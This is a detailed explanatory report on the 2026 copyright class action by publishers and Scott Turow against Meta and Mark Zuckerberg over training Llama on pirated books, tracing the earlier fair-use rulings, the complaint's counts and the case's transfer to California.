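# The publishers' and Scott Turow's suit against Meta and Mark Zuckerberg: the court proceedings since May 2026

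## The earlier rulings on AI training and the stages of a class action

*Elsevier v. Meta* is a proposed class action over the training of Llama, Meta's family of language models. Five publishers (Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette, Macmillan and McGraw Hill), the novelist Scott Turow and his company S.C.R.I.B.E. accuse Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, of copying books and journal articles without permission to train the models. They filed the suit in New York on 5 May 2026, and a judge there sent it to the Northern District of California in September. On 22 October Judge Vince Chhabria found it related to *Kadrey v. Meta*, an older suit by authors over the same models. By that date, no judge in the new case had certified a class or ruled on whether the copying was lawful.

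### The stages of a class action

A class action lets a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group with the same grievance. It starts like any other civil suit, with a complaint in which the plaintiffs set out what they say the defendant did and which laws it broke. Until a judge certifies the class, the suit is a proposed class action, and a ruling on the merits binds only the named parties.

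Defendants usually respond with motions. In a motion to dismiss, a defendant asks the judge to end a claim because it would fail even if every alleged fact were true, or because the court lacks power over the defendant. In a motion to transfer, a defendant asks to move the case to a different federal district, usually on grounds of convenience, and the ruling doesn't decide who is right. Dismissal can greatly narrow a case. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* pleaded six kinds of claim, from copyright infringement to negligence, and only direct infringement survived the first round, though Chhabria later let them add claims.

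Any claims that survive go into discovery, where each side must hand over documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. Then either side may move for summary judgment, arguing that the facts are undisputed and there is nothing for a jury to decide. If the parties genuinely disagree about a fact that matters, the motion fails and that issue goes to trial.

Class certification is a ruling, under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that a suit may proceed on behalf of the whole group. The plaintiffs must show, among other things, that the members' claims raise common questions and that the named plaintiffs and their lawyers will represent the other members fairly. In a suit for damages, the judgment binds every member who has not opted out. Most certified cases settle before trial, and the judge must approve any class settlement.

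Courts often decide class certification before summary judgment, but they don't have to. Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, explained that a defendant who wins summary judgment first avoids the cost of fighting over certification, but the ruling binds only the named plaintiffs, and everyone else in the proposed class can still sue on the same claims. Meta proposed deciding summary judgment first, and Chhabria agreed, so Meta's 2025 victory did not bar the publishers' suit in 2026.

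### Fair use

Meta did not dispute in *Kadrey* that it had copied the authors' books. It relied on fair use, the defence in American law that permits some copying without permission. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the defendant used;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

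Most of the argument under the first factor is about whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a further purpose instead of just taking the original's place. Under the second, novels get more protection than computer code. How much may be copied under the third depends on the first, since a good enough purpose can justify copying a whole work. The fourth is about whether people would buy or read the copy, or what the copying made possible, in place of the original. A harsh review may ruin a book's sales, but that harm does not count because nobody reads the review instead of the book.

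Judges weigh the factors together rather than counting them. The defendant carries the burden of proof. A jury settles any disputed facts, and the judge then decides whether those facts amount to fair use. As Chhabria pointed out, a copier that loses on fair use usually has to pay for a licence, and does not necessarily have to shut its product down.

### Kadrey v. Meta

The thirteen plaintiffs in *Kadrey*, among them Sarah Silverman, Junot Díaz and Ta-Nehisi Coates, wanted to represent every owner of a copyrighted work that Meta had used to train Llama. Chhabria's account of how Meta got their books draws on the company's own documents and witnesses. Meta first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. It found this harder than expected, partly because publishers generally did not hold the right to license books for AI training; the individual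 authors did. (That finding could be awkward for a suit led by publishers, though it concerned trade books and the contracts of a few years ago.)

In October 2022 Meta downloaded Library Genesis, or LibGen, a "shadow library" of pirated books and articles, at first to find out whether such books were worth paying for. In spring 2023, after the licensing effort failed and the question was escalated to Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies. In early 2024 it added Anna's Archive, a compilation of several shadow libraries. Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of the thirteen authors' books in total.

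Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025. He found that the first factor clearly favored Meta because its use of the plaintiffs' books was highly transformative. People read the books for entertainment or education, whereas Meta copied them to build a tool that edits emails, translates and writes code. Downloading pirated copies did not change this, because he judged the downloading by its ultimate purpose, which was training. The second factor favored the authors but carried little weight. The third favored Meta even though it had copied entire books, because models train better on whole books than on parts of them.

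Because the first factor favored Meta so strongly, the authors could generally win only by prevailing decisively on market harm. Chhabria considered three theories of market harm.

The evidence indicated that readers could not get the books free by having Llama reproduce them. Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract training text and could not get more than 50 words and punctuation marks of any plaintiff's book out of any model. The plaintiffs' expert extracted 50 in 60% of tests with the model most prone to reproducing text, and conceded that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books.

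The authors focused mainly on a different argument, that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for AI training. Chhabria rejected it as circular. By definition, no fair use defendant has paid for the use in question, so if the missing fee counted as harm, the copyright owner would win the fourth factor every time.

The theory he took seriously was market dilution, which holds that a model trained on books can help people produce so many competing books that the originals lose sales, even if no output copies anything. He expected the damage to be uneven. Readers would keep buying Agatha Christie, but a flood of machine-written mysteries could keep her successor from being noticed. He thought romance and spy novels, gardening guides and news articles were vulnerable, and memoirs less so, since people read a memoir because of who wrote it.

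Meta and a group of law professors objected that competition from non-infringing works is legitimate and that copyright has never protected anyone from it. The objection has some force, since an author has no claim against a rival who reads her novels and then writes a better one. Chhabria answered that a reader who buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one has still substituted one for the other, and that earlier courts could ignore such indirect effects because they were comparing an original with one later work, not with millions. He said courts should ask how much more machine-written works harm the market when the model trained on copyrighted books than they would if language models had learned from other material. He thought there would usually be a real difference, since training on books makes models better at long and creative writing.

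But the authors lost on this point. They had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on their sales shortly afterwards. The authors had no figures to counter this, only a short passage in an expert report about AI-generated books appearing on Amazon. Chhabria said they had not shown whether Llama could write such books, whether those books competed with their own, how many sales they lost as a result, or how that would compare with a world in which Meta could not copy their books. He granted that his conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality", but said he could decide only on the evidence he had.

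The ruling was therefore narrow. Chhabria wrote that it affected the rights of thirteen people and showed only that they "made the wrong arguments and failed to develop a record" for the right one. He expected plaintiffs with better evidence to win often. This is a strong signal because he now has the publishers' case, but it is still a prediction. Since Meta won anyway, the outcome did not depend on his view that dilution counts as market harm, and another judge can disregard it. The theory is also a little difficult to use in a class action. If dilution hurts the market for gardening guides but not for memoirs, Meta can argue that market harm must be decided work by work rather than for the whole class.

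The one claim that survived was about distribution. Meta had downloaded the shadow libraries by torrenting, in which a user collects pieces of a file from many other users and, under common default settings, uploads pieces to others at the same time. A Meta engineer wrote a script to stop uploading once a download was complete, but apparently not during the download. The authors argued that Meta must therefore have distributed pirated books as well as copied them. Chhabria left this claim for later because copyright law treats distribution as a separate right, neither side had asked for summary judgment on it, and the evidence was incomplete. Two days after the main ruling, he rejected the claim that Meta had illegally removed copyright management information (such as author, title and copyright notice), because the underlying copying was fair use. He also said in a footnote that Meta might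 be liable for contributory infringement if its downloading had materially helped the shadow libraries' own infringement, but the thirteen authors had not brought that claim.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Two days before the *Kadrey* ruling, Judge William Alsup of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, decided a similar dispute between three authors and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. His order in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) also found that training was fair use, in more favorable terms than Chhabria's. But Alsup divided Anthropic's conduct into separate uses and judged each one on its own.

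Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept all the files in a permanent central library, from which its engineers chose selections for training. Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, and so was the scanning, because each digital file replaced a printed copy that Anthropic had paid for. He held that keeping the pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic kept them even after deciding never to train on them, and he considered them an ordinary library that the company had declined to pay for. He ordered a trial over the pirated library copies and later certified a class, and the case settled for about $1.5 billion, according to *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

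The two judges disagreed openly on two points, one of which was dilution. Alsup assumed that Claude would lead to an explosion of competing works but thought this made no difference, because teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same and the Copyright Act does not protect authors against competition. Chhabria called the analogy inapt, because a child taught to write does not become a device with which anyone can produce countless books. He seems to be right about the factual difference, but whether it matters legally is in dispute.

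The two judges also differed on piracy, where Chhabria was more lenient. He judged the download by its purpose, which was training. Alsup doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it used the copy for training at once and then deleted it, though he did not need to go that far to decide the case. He quoted Anthropic's concession at the hearing that if a research purpose let anyone take any textbook, it "would destroy the academic publishing market". Three of the five publishers now suing Meta are in that market.

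Each side in the new case therefore has something to like in Chhabria's earlier ruling, which may help explain why the publishers asked for him and why, by their account, Meta agreed. Both details come from PayAuthors' *Publishers ask that their transferred suit against Meta be assigned to Judge* (2026), published on a site that sells services to authors.

### What binds the court

Neither ruling binds other judges, even in the same district. Chhabria's own ruling does not formally bind him either, since the publishers were not parties to *Kadrey*, though he would presumably want a reason to depart from it.

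An appeal court has since ruled on AI training, though on different facts. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, in Philadelphia, ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had built a legal search engine. Ross's contractors had written the system's training material using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' research service Westlaw places above court opinions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the panel that this was not fair use, because Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first by an American appeal court on whether AI training can be fair use.

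The Thomson Reuters ruling has encouraged rightsholders. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents them. But Ross's system only returned passages from existing court opinions, and Montgomery-Reeves stressed that it was not generative AI. In 2025, Alsup had declined to follow the trial court's decision in the same dispute for that reason. The case also did not test market dilution, because Ross was selling a direct substitute for Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it.

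Courts in California must follow the Ninth Circuit's decisions, not the Third Circuit's. In June 2026 the *Kadrey* authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his fair use ruling to the Ninth Circuit, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). When Williams (2026) surveyed the cases on 5 November in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, American courts had still not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work.

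## The complaint of May 2026

The publishers and Turow filed their complaint in the Southern District of New York, as case 1:26-cv-03689, ten months after Chhabria had explained how the *Kadrey* plaintiffs might have won. Their press release, *Publishers and Authors File Class Action Lawsuit Against Meta and Zuckerberg* (2026), describes the case as the first AI suit by major publishing houses. *Major Publishers Challenge AI Training Practices in Landmark Copyright Suit Against Meta* (Batliner, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that the case is built around two issues from the 2025 rulings: where the training data came from, and whether the copying harmed the market.

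No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations, but some of the internal Meta messages that the plaintiffs quote were already evidence in *Kadrey*.

### The six counts

The plaintiffs divide Meta's conduct into six counts in their *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026).

| Count | Act alleged | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| I | Copying books and articles by torrenting | Meta and Zuckerberg |
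| II | Copying them by downloading web scrapes | Meta and Zuckerberg |
| III | Copying them again to train Llama | Meta and Zuckerberg |
| IV | Distributing them while torrenting | Meta and Zuckerberg |
| V | Contributory infringement through Meta's torrenting | Zuckerberg |
| VI | Removing or altering copyright management information | Meta |

Counts I to IV allege direct infringement, so the plaintiffs must prove that they own valid copyrights and that the defendant copied or distributed the works without permission. They do not have to prove that the defendant knew this was illegal, but willful infringement allows higher damages, which helps explain why they quote so many worried employees.

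**Count I** concerns the downloading itself. The plaintiffs allege that Meta torrented more than two million publications from LibGen in 2022, then torrented Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 pirated books, and returned to LibGen from spring 2023. In 2024, after authors had sued, it allegedly acquired over 81 terabytes through Anna's Archive. The plaintiffs put the total at more than 267 terabytes, which they equate to hundreds of millions of publications. That conversion is hard to check. Elsewhere they equate 40 terabytes to about five million 650-page books, and at that rate 267 terabytes would hold about 33 million. Short journal articles may explain the gap, but some files are probably duplicates because Anna's Archive includes LibGen.

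As evidence of willfulness, the plaintiffs quote a Meta program manager who wrote in October 2022 that "using pirated material should be beyond our ethical threshold". They also allege that Meta masked its IP addresses so that nobody could trace the downloads to its servers.

**Count II** extends the claims beyond the shadow libraries to datasets drawn from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of web pages and releases them for free. The plaintiffs allege that Meta made its own filtered version, CCNet, and also used C4, which Google had filtered. By their figures, CCNet supplied 67% of the training material for the first Llama model and C4 another 15%. They allege that C4 contains books from the pirate site Z-Library, pages from at least 27 other sites that the US government has identified as piracy markets, and text from behind the paywall of Scribd, a subscription library. They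 count each download of a new Common Crawl release as a separate infringement.

The plaintiffs will have to show that their own works were in these datasets. They point out that the copyright symbol appears more than 200 million times in C4, but that proves little, since ordinary web pages carry the symbol too. If they succeed, the case could also affect developers who trained on web scrapes and never torrented anything.

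**Count III** covers the copies Meta made during training. Engineers save a book into a training directory, strip out its formatting, split the text into tokens (the small units a model processes) and load them into memory. The plaintiffs treat each step as another reproduction and say Meta repeated the process for each model from Llama 1 to Llama 4 and for the later Muse Spark. In *Kadrey*, Meta did not deny copying the books, so the dispute over this count will probably be about fair use.

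Treating the downloads separately from the training helps the plaintiffs less before Judge Chhabria, who did not judge the two separately, than it would before Judge Alsup, who did so in *Bartz*.

**Count IV** concerns the question Chhabria left open in 2025, whether Meta also uploaded pirated books to other people. The plaintiffs now cite Meta's logs from April to July 2024, which they allege show 134.6 terabytes downloaded by torrent and 40.42 terabytes uploaded. They also allege that Meta never disabled BitTorrent's default sharing settings, which is hard to reconcile with the engineer's script described in *Kadrey*.

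The plaintiffs must connect those uploads to particular works. Meta argued in *Kadrey* that uploading some data would not mean it had uploaded any of the plaintiffs' books. The argument looks weaker against publishers with very large catalogues, but it could still be a problem for a class member who owns the copyright in only one book.

**Count V** is an alternative to Counts I and IV, in case the court finds that Meta did the torrenting but that Zuckerberg did not directly infringe. The plaintiffs would have to prove that Meta infringed and that Zuckerberg brought this about. Six weeks before they sued, the Supreme Court narrowed this kind of liability in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose customers infringed music copyrights. According to Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music*, a copyright owner must now show that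 the provider intended its service to be used for infringement. The owner can do this by showing that the provider induced the infringement, for instance by actively encouraging it, or offered a service tailored to infringement. The plaintiffs therefore allege that Zuckerberg "actively encouraged" the torrenting.

The count does not cover web scraping or training. The plaintiffs also did not accuse Meta of contributing to the shadow libraries' own infringement, although Chhabria had raised that possibility in *Kadrey*.

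**Count VI** is about copyright management information, which usually appears at the beginning or end of a book. The plaintiffs must prove that Meta intentionally removed or altered this information and knew or had reason to know that doing so would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement. They allege that Meta wrote scripts to delete the information from LibGen books and removed it from every book in Books3.

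Meta could answer that this was routine cleaning. In a message the plaintiffs themselves quote, which supports that answer, a senior manager on the Llama team wrote that the team sometimes removed copyright text because it was "very repeated across datasets". But the plaintiffs say Meta left the same information in public-domain books from Project Gutenberg while training on both collections. If true, this is good evidence that the deletions were selective.

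Count VI may still depend on the other counts. In March 2025, Chhabria declined to dismiss a similar claim, though he found it a "closer call", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria allows Kadrey plaintiffs to proceed against Meta* (2025). The claim failed that June, after he found fair use. In his *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), he added that proof of unlawful uploading would not have saved it. The authors argued that Meta had hidden what Llama was trained on, and a copyright notice in Llama's output would not have revealed any uploading. On that reasoning, the publishers could win Count IV and still lose Count VI.

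### The abandoned licensing talks

The plaintiffs allege that Meta knew how to license text and chose to stop. In 2022 it bought four licences from publishers of books in African languages. Between January and April 2023 it discussed raising its budget for licensing datasets from $17 million to $200 million, and it approached major publishers. In early April, after employees had referred the question to Zuckerberg, the business development team received verbal instructions to stop. One employee explained that if Meta licensed a single book, "we won't be able to lean into the fair use strategy". Another testified that they had compared LibGen with a publisher's catalogue, and the plaintiffs allege that Meta decided not to pay because LibGen already had most of the books.

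The evidence in *Kadrey* was more favourable to Meta. Some publishers had apparently ignored its approaches, and only one had proposed a price. The employee's remark about fair use is also less damning than it first sounds, because it suggests that Meta was protecting a legal defence. Chhabria's June 2025 order cited Ninth Circuit precedent that infringement is not willful if the infringer reasonably believed the use was fair. The plaintiffs can answer with a December 2023 Meta memo that described LibGen as "a dataset we know to be pirated".

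They also claim the lost licence fees as market harm, citing a growing trade in AI training licences and Meta's later deals with Fox News, CNN and *USA Today*. Chhabria may reject this argument, since in *Kadrey* he called both it and the authors' claim that Llama could reproduce their books "clear losers". But the plaintiffs wrote the complaint for a court in New York, which his opinion did not bind.

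### Llama's output and the market for books

The publishers have a better example of Llama reproducing a book than the authors in *Kadrey* had. When they gave Llama two short sentences from James Stewart's *Calculus*, a Cengage textbook, it continued with a nearly identical version of the passage. The excerpt is about 200 words long and includes Stewart's examples of postage costs and the 1994 Northridge earthquake. Neither side's expert in *Kadrey* got Llama to reproduce nearly as much. However, this is one passage from the opening section of a best-selling textbook, and other people may well have copied it widely on the web. The plaintiffs also do not say which version of Llama they used.

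Most of their other examples are substitutes rather than copies, and they call Llama an "infinite substitution machine". It allegedly produced:

- an outline of V. E. Schwab's fantasy novel *A Darker Shade of Magic* for a user who said they had no time to read or buy it;
- an imitation of the first chapter of Sylvia Day's romance *One With You*, with the same central couple;
- a study guide to a McGraw Hill textbook on public speaking;
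- a full-length version of an Elsevier research article, with invented data and citations.

Some of these would make poor substitutes. Llama's summary of an article on quantum physics and consciousness suggested that the author defended a theory he had rejected. The plaintiffs answer that most readers would not notice such an error. That is plausible, but a university library is unlikely to cancel a journal subscription because of summaries like this.

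The plaintiffs do not claim in any of the six counts that these outputs are themselves infringements. Michael Goodyear, a professor at New York Law School, says in CBS News' *Publishers, author Scott Turow accuse Meta and Mark Zuckerberg of training AI* that they use the examples only to support their claim that the training was unlawful. The examples therefore matter mainly to the fourth fair use factor, market harm.

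The biggest change from *Kadrey* is that the publishers plead market dilution from the start, even quoting Chhabria's description of it. To show that Llama itself can write competing books, they cite a user who boasted of getting a 100-chapter book from Llama 3.1 with one prompt. They also had Llama write a sequel to Turow's *Innocent*, which came to ten chapters but fewer than 5,000 words, about the length of a short story. (It also turns Tommy Molto, the prosecutor in Turow's novels, into the hero's defence lawyer.)

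The publishers' wider range of works helps them argue that AI-generated books compete with their own. Their 27 example titles include romances, textbooks, research articles and a guide to Glacier National Park, but no memoirs, which Chhabria thought less vulnerable to such competition. Llama readily wrote a guide to another park in the style of Becky Lomax, who wrote the Glacier guide. Copyright does not protect style, but that does not matter under the dilution theory. Turow is a less helpful example because he has sold more than 40 million books, and Chhabria doubted that readers would desert famous authors.

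The publishers offer less evidence of lost sales. They cite a 2026 study of hundreds of titles in Amazon's "Success" self-help category, which found that about three-quarters were probably written by AI. They also cite a writer who published 171 books in seven years and left an AI prompt in one of them. They do not link these books to Llama or give figures for sales that any plaintiff lost. On whether training on copyrighted books made the problem worse, they mention research in which readers preferred output from models trained on such works to output from models trained on more general text.

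That may be enough at this stage, since a complaint only has to make a plausible claim, but the plaintiffs will need evidence by summary judgment. Batliner suggests that publishers are better placed to provide it because they have detailed market data. That seems right, but the complaint doesn't include the data.

### The proposed class

The plaintiffs want to represent every legal or beneficial owner of all or part of a registered copyright in certain books and journal articles. A beneficial owner is typically an author who has transferred the copyright to a publisher in return for royalties, so one book can bring both its author and its publisher into the class. A book must have an International Standard Book Number (ISBN). An article must have either a Digital Object Identifier (DOI) or an International Standard Serial Number (ISSN), the number that identifies a journal. Meta must also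 have done at least one of these things without the owner's permission:

1. copied the work by torrenting it or by copying web scrapes;
2. distributed it while torrenting;
3. copied it while developing or training a Llama model.

To qualify, the work must also have been registered with the US Copyright Office either within three months of publication, or within five years of publication and before Meta copied or distributed it. The class period starts no later than 1 October 2022 and runs to the present.

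The registration deadlines follow the Copyright Act. Owners who register too late generally cannot claim statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of financial loss, and registration within five years of publication creates a presumption that the copyright is valid. The definition makes the class easier to manage but excludes many people, such as self-published novelists whose books have no ISBN and scholars whose articles nobody registered, even if Meta trained on their work.

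The definition also excludes the defendants, government bodies, the judge's family, the lawyers in the case, anyone who opts out and anyone whose claims a court has finally decided. The plaintiffs do not know how large the class is. They refer to "many thousands" of infringed copyrights in one place and to "likely millions of works" in another.

To justify a class action, the plaintiffs list ten questions that they say all class members share, such as whether Meta torrented the works and whether it acted willfully. Fair use does not appear by name, although several of the questions concern whether the copying was infringement, which depends on fair use. The omission is understandable, because fair use depends partly on market harm, the part of the case most likely to differ between a calculus textbook and a thriller.

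### The relief sought and Meta's reply

The plaintiffs ask for a jury trial, certification of the class and rulings that the defendants broke the law. They seek statutory damages up to the legal maximum or, if they prefer, their actual losses, plus the defendants' profits on the copyright claims. They also want legal fees, interest and an injunction against further infringement.

The plaintiffs also ask the court to order Meta to give a full account of the works it used to train Llama, how it obtained and processed them, and what the models can do. They want Meta to destroy all infringing copies under the court's supervision and confirm this in a sworn report. They do not explicitly ask for the Llama models to be destroyed, but they allege that Llama "memorizes and stores copyrighted expression", which would let them argue later that a model is itself an infringing copy.

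Meta spokesperson Nkechi Nneji responded to the suit in NPR's *Scott Turow's latest real-life legal thriller* (2026), saying that courts had "rightly found" that training AI on copyrighted material can be fair use and that Meta would "fight this lawsuit aggressively." AP and CBS News quoted the same statement. Her description of the courts' findings was accurate for *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, but the quoted remarks did not address the allegations about torrenting and uploading.

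## The New York phase and the transfer to California, May to September 2026

The suit spent less than five months in New York, where the main dispute was whether it should stay. Judge P. Kevin Castel, who was assigned the case, refused to let a textbook author join it and transferred it to California on 25 September.

There is no report of an amended complaint in New York or of a motion to dismiss by Meta. At the end of November 2026, the original complaint was still the only case document on *Meta Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, a web page run by Keller Rohrback, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. That isn't surprising, since defendants who ask for a transfer often try to delay answering the complaint until they know which judge will hear the case.

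### A textbook author asks to join

On 29 May, Kenneth Saladin, a retired biology professor at Georgia College & State University, asked to intervene, which means joining a suit that other people have started. He wanted to represent the authors of textbooks, whose interests he considered distinct from their publishers'. (McGraw Hill, one of the plaintiffs, publishes his own anatomy textbook.)

Castel denied Saladin's request to intervene but said he could ask again when the court considered class certification, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Proposed-Intervenor Dr. Kenneth Saladin loses bid to intervene in Elsevier v. Meta* (2026). That timing makes sense because the court only has to decide who represents which authors if there is going to be a class.

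Rather than wait, Saladin and several other textbook authors filed their own proposed class action against Meta in the Northern District of California. Law360's *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training* also covered the suit. If anything, the filing helped Meta, which was by then arguing that litigation over Llama belonged in that court.

Castel also disclosed that his wife, Mary Castel, had published a book with Kent State University Press in June 2025. The publishers' class definition excludes the judge's family, so she could not have been a class member while he had the case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World pointed out that the book probably came out too late for Meta to have trained on it.

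### Meta's motion to transfer

Meta filed its motion to transfer the case to the Northern District of California on 26 June. The fullest public commentary on the motion is Authors Alliance's *Elsevier is Suing Meta For Whom?* (2026). Authors Alliance is sceptical of large copyright class actions and had asked the Ninth Circuit to review the one in *Bartz*. It thought Meta had a strong case for transfer because the suit overlapped with *Kadrey* and the other suits already pending in California.

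Authors Alliance described the motion as "a battle for control over the litigation, albeit a minor one". It suggested that the publishers chose New York because it was convenient for them and more expensive for Meta, while Meta wanted lower costs and a court it already knew. This is an outsider's plausible guess at the motives, but it leaves out the law that each court would have to apply, which probably mattered to the publishers at least as much as Meta's costs.

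### The transfer test

The governing statute, 28 U.S.C. 1404(a), permits a federal judge to move a civil suit "for the convenience of parties and witnesses, in the interest of justice", as quoted in Loeb & Loeb's summary of another AI case, *Dow Jones and Company, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). The judge decides in two steps.

The judge first asks whether the plaintiffs could have filed the suit in the other district. This is easy to show for Meta. internetcases' *New Jersey court sends OKLegal.com suit against Meta to California* describes a ruling that the Northern District of California qualified because Meta has its principal place of business there and Zuckerberg resides there.

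The judge then decides whether the transfer is justified. In New York's federal courts, the party that wants the transfer has to make a clear and convincing case for it, so the suit normally stays where it is if the considerations are evenly balanced. The judge has wide discretion over how to weigh the following considerations.

- Witnesses. The people who downloaded the books and trained the models worked for a company based in California, while most of the publishers' witnesses on sales and licensing are probably in or near New York. Judges worry most about witnesses whom neither side employs. A court generally cannot force someone to travel more than 100 miles to testify at a trial outside their own state, so a former Meta engineer in California could refuse to appear in New York.
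- Evidence. Meta's logs and emails are electronic, and lawyers can read them anywhere. Their location therefore counts for less than it did when evidence came in filing cabinets.
- The plaintiffs' choice of court. Judges usually respect it, particularly when the plaintiffs sue at home, as Hachette, Macmillan and McGraw Hill did. They respect it less when the plaintiffs live elsewhere or want to represent a class spread across the country.
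- Efficiency. If a judge elsewhere already knows the facts, a second judge would have to repeat the work and might reach a conflicting result.

The last of these was probably Meta's best argument. Chhabria had been handling *Kadrey* since 2023 and had written a long opinion on how Meta acquired its books. The publishers had also based part of their complaint on internal messages that came out in that case, which made it harder for them to argue the two disputes were separate.

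Results under this test vary, even for technology companies seeking transfer to the same court. The judge in the New Jersey case granted the transfer, but the defendants had also relied on a clause in Instagram's terms of use about where users can sue.

The precedent that should have encouraged the publishers most came from Castel's own courthouse. In August 2025, Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss a suit by the New York publishers of *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* against Perplexity, a California AI search company, or to transfer it to California, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Perplexity AI Can't Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025). But Meta's position differed greatly from Perplexity's because Meta could point to *Kadrey*.

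### New York's jurisdiction over Zuckerberg

Suing Zuckerberg personally complicated the choice of New York, because a court needs personal jurisdiction over a defendant to issue a binding judgment against him. Meta's business in New York would not by itself have given the court jurisdiction over Zuckerberg. The publishers would have needed to connect his own conduct to the state.

The publishers had some support in case law for suing Zuckerberg in New York. In *Penguin Group v. American Buddha* (2011), the state's highest court considered an out-of-state website that had posted copies of a New York publisher's books. It held that the publisher was injured in New York, where it was based, and not where the copying took place. Under the state's rules, the publishers suing Zuckerberg would still have had to show that he should have expected his acts to have consequences in New York and that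 he earned substantial revenue from interstate commerce. The *American Buddha* court also relied on how easily anyone could read books posted online. That reasoning fits the claim that Meta uploaded pirated books to strangers better than the claim that it trained a model on them in private.

Failla's decision in the Perplexity case was only partly useful here. Loeb & Loeb explains that her finding of jurisdiction over Perplexity also made New York a proper venue for the copyright claims, because a company counts as residing wherever a court has jurisdiction over it. But the publishers in that case had not sued Perplexity's chief executive, so the decision did not address venue for a defendant like Zuckerberg.

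There is no report that Zuckerberg challenged the New York court's jurisdiction over him, and Castel did not need to decide the question, because a federal court there can transfer a case without first deciding whether it has jurisdiction over the defendant. A jurisdictional objection would be much weaker in California, since Zuckerberg allegedly made the disputed decisions at a company based there. The transfer therefore deprived him of a possible ground for dismissal, but it does not affect whether he is personally liable.

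### The parallel dispute with Google

On 10 July, while Meta's motion was pending, Hachette, Cengage, Elsevier, Turow and S.C.R.I.B.E. sued Google in the Southern District of New York over the training of its Gemini models. The four counts in this *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* resemble those against Meta, but a claim about copies taken from Google Books and other Google services replaces the torrenting claims. Google also asked to move the case to the Northern District of California, and the arguments over that request give a good idea of how the publishers defend New York as the venue.

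The publishers were in a weaker position against Google than against Meta. Hachette and Cengage had earlier tried to join *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, a proposed class action by authors before Judge Eumi Lee in California. At the hearing on that request, quoted in Google (2026), the publishers' lawyer conceded that if Lee did not certify a class, "this probably isn't the lane for publishers". Lee replied that they seemed to be hedging their bets, which she called "problematic". They sued in New York nearly five months after the hearing, before Lee had ruled.

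In *Reply in Support of Request for Pre-Motion Conference*, Google's lawyer, Nikolaides (2026), relied heavily on the first-filed rule, which creates a presumption in favour of the earlier of two overlapping suits pending in different federal courts. A tie under section 1404(a) usually favours the party opposing transfer, but under this rule it favours the party seeking it. Nikolaides argued that the publishers had all but conceded a tie by writing that the convenience factors "favor this District or are neutral".

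The publishers answered that their suit went beyond the California one by covering journal articles, works that Google had copied without using them for training, American copyrights held abroad, and the removal of copyright management information. Nikolaides replied that all of this arose from the same training of the same models, which Lee had supervised through more than eighteen months of discovery. I find this persuasive about discovery but less so about the law, because a claim about deleted copyright notices raises different legal questions from a claim about copying.

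The publishers also called New York "the historic center of U.S. publishing" and noted that Google has staff there who work on generative AI or licensing, and that the Authors Guild's long case over Google Books was heard in the same court. Nikolaides answered that three of the five plaintiffs lived elsewhere, that they wanted to represent a worldwide class, and that the relevant engineers and training records were in California. He accused them of "forum-shopping".

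Some of Google's best arguments for transfer applied only to Google, such as the publishers' attempt to join the California case and the contracts in which, Google said, some of them had agreed to sue in California. Its arguments about engineers, records and an older overlapping case also apply to Meta. But the suit against Meta has two more New York publishers, Macmillan and McGraw Hill, so the publishers had a stronger argument for suing in their home state.

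Judge Loretta Preska heard argument on Google's request on 8 October and reserved her decision. She had not ruled by the next day, when PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026) appeared. Castel's order in the Meta case does not bind her.

### The order of 25 September

Castel ordered the transfer on 25 September 2026, in entry 101 on the New York docket. The case number in California is 26-cv-11415. Reports of the order do not give his reasons. The overlap with *Kadrey* is the most likely explanation, but he may have given more weight to Meta's witnesses or to the national reach of the proposed class.

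A party that loses a transfer motion usually cannot appeal immediately. It can ask an appeal court for a writ of mandamus, an order correcting a lower court's clear error, but appeal courts rarely grant one. There is no report that the publishers sought one. According to PayAuthors, within three weeks they were asking for Chhabria to hear the case, arguing that having one judge would avoid duplicated work and conflicting results. Google was making much the same argument against them in New York.

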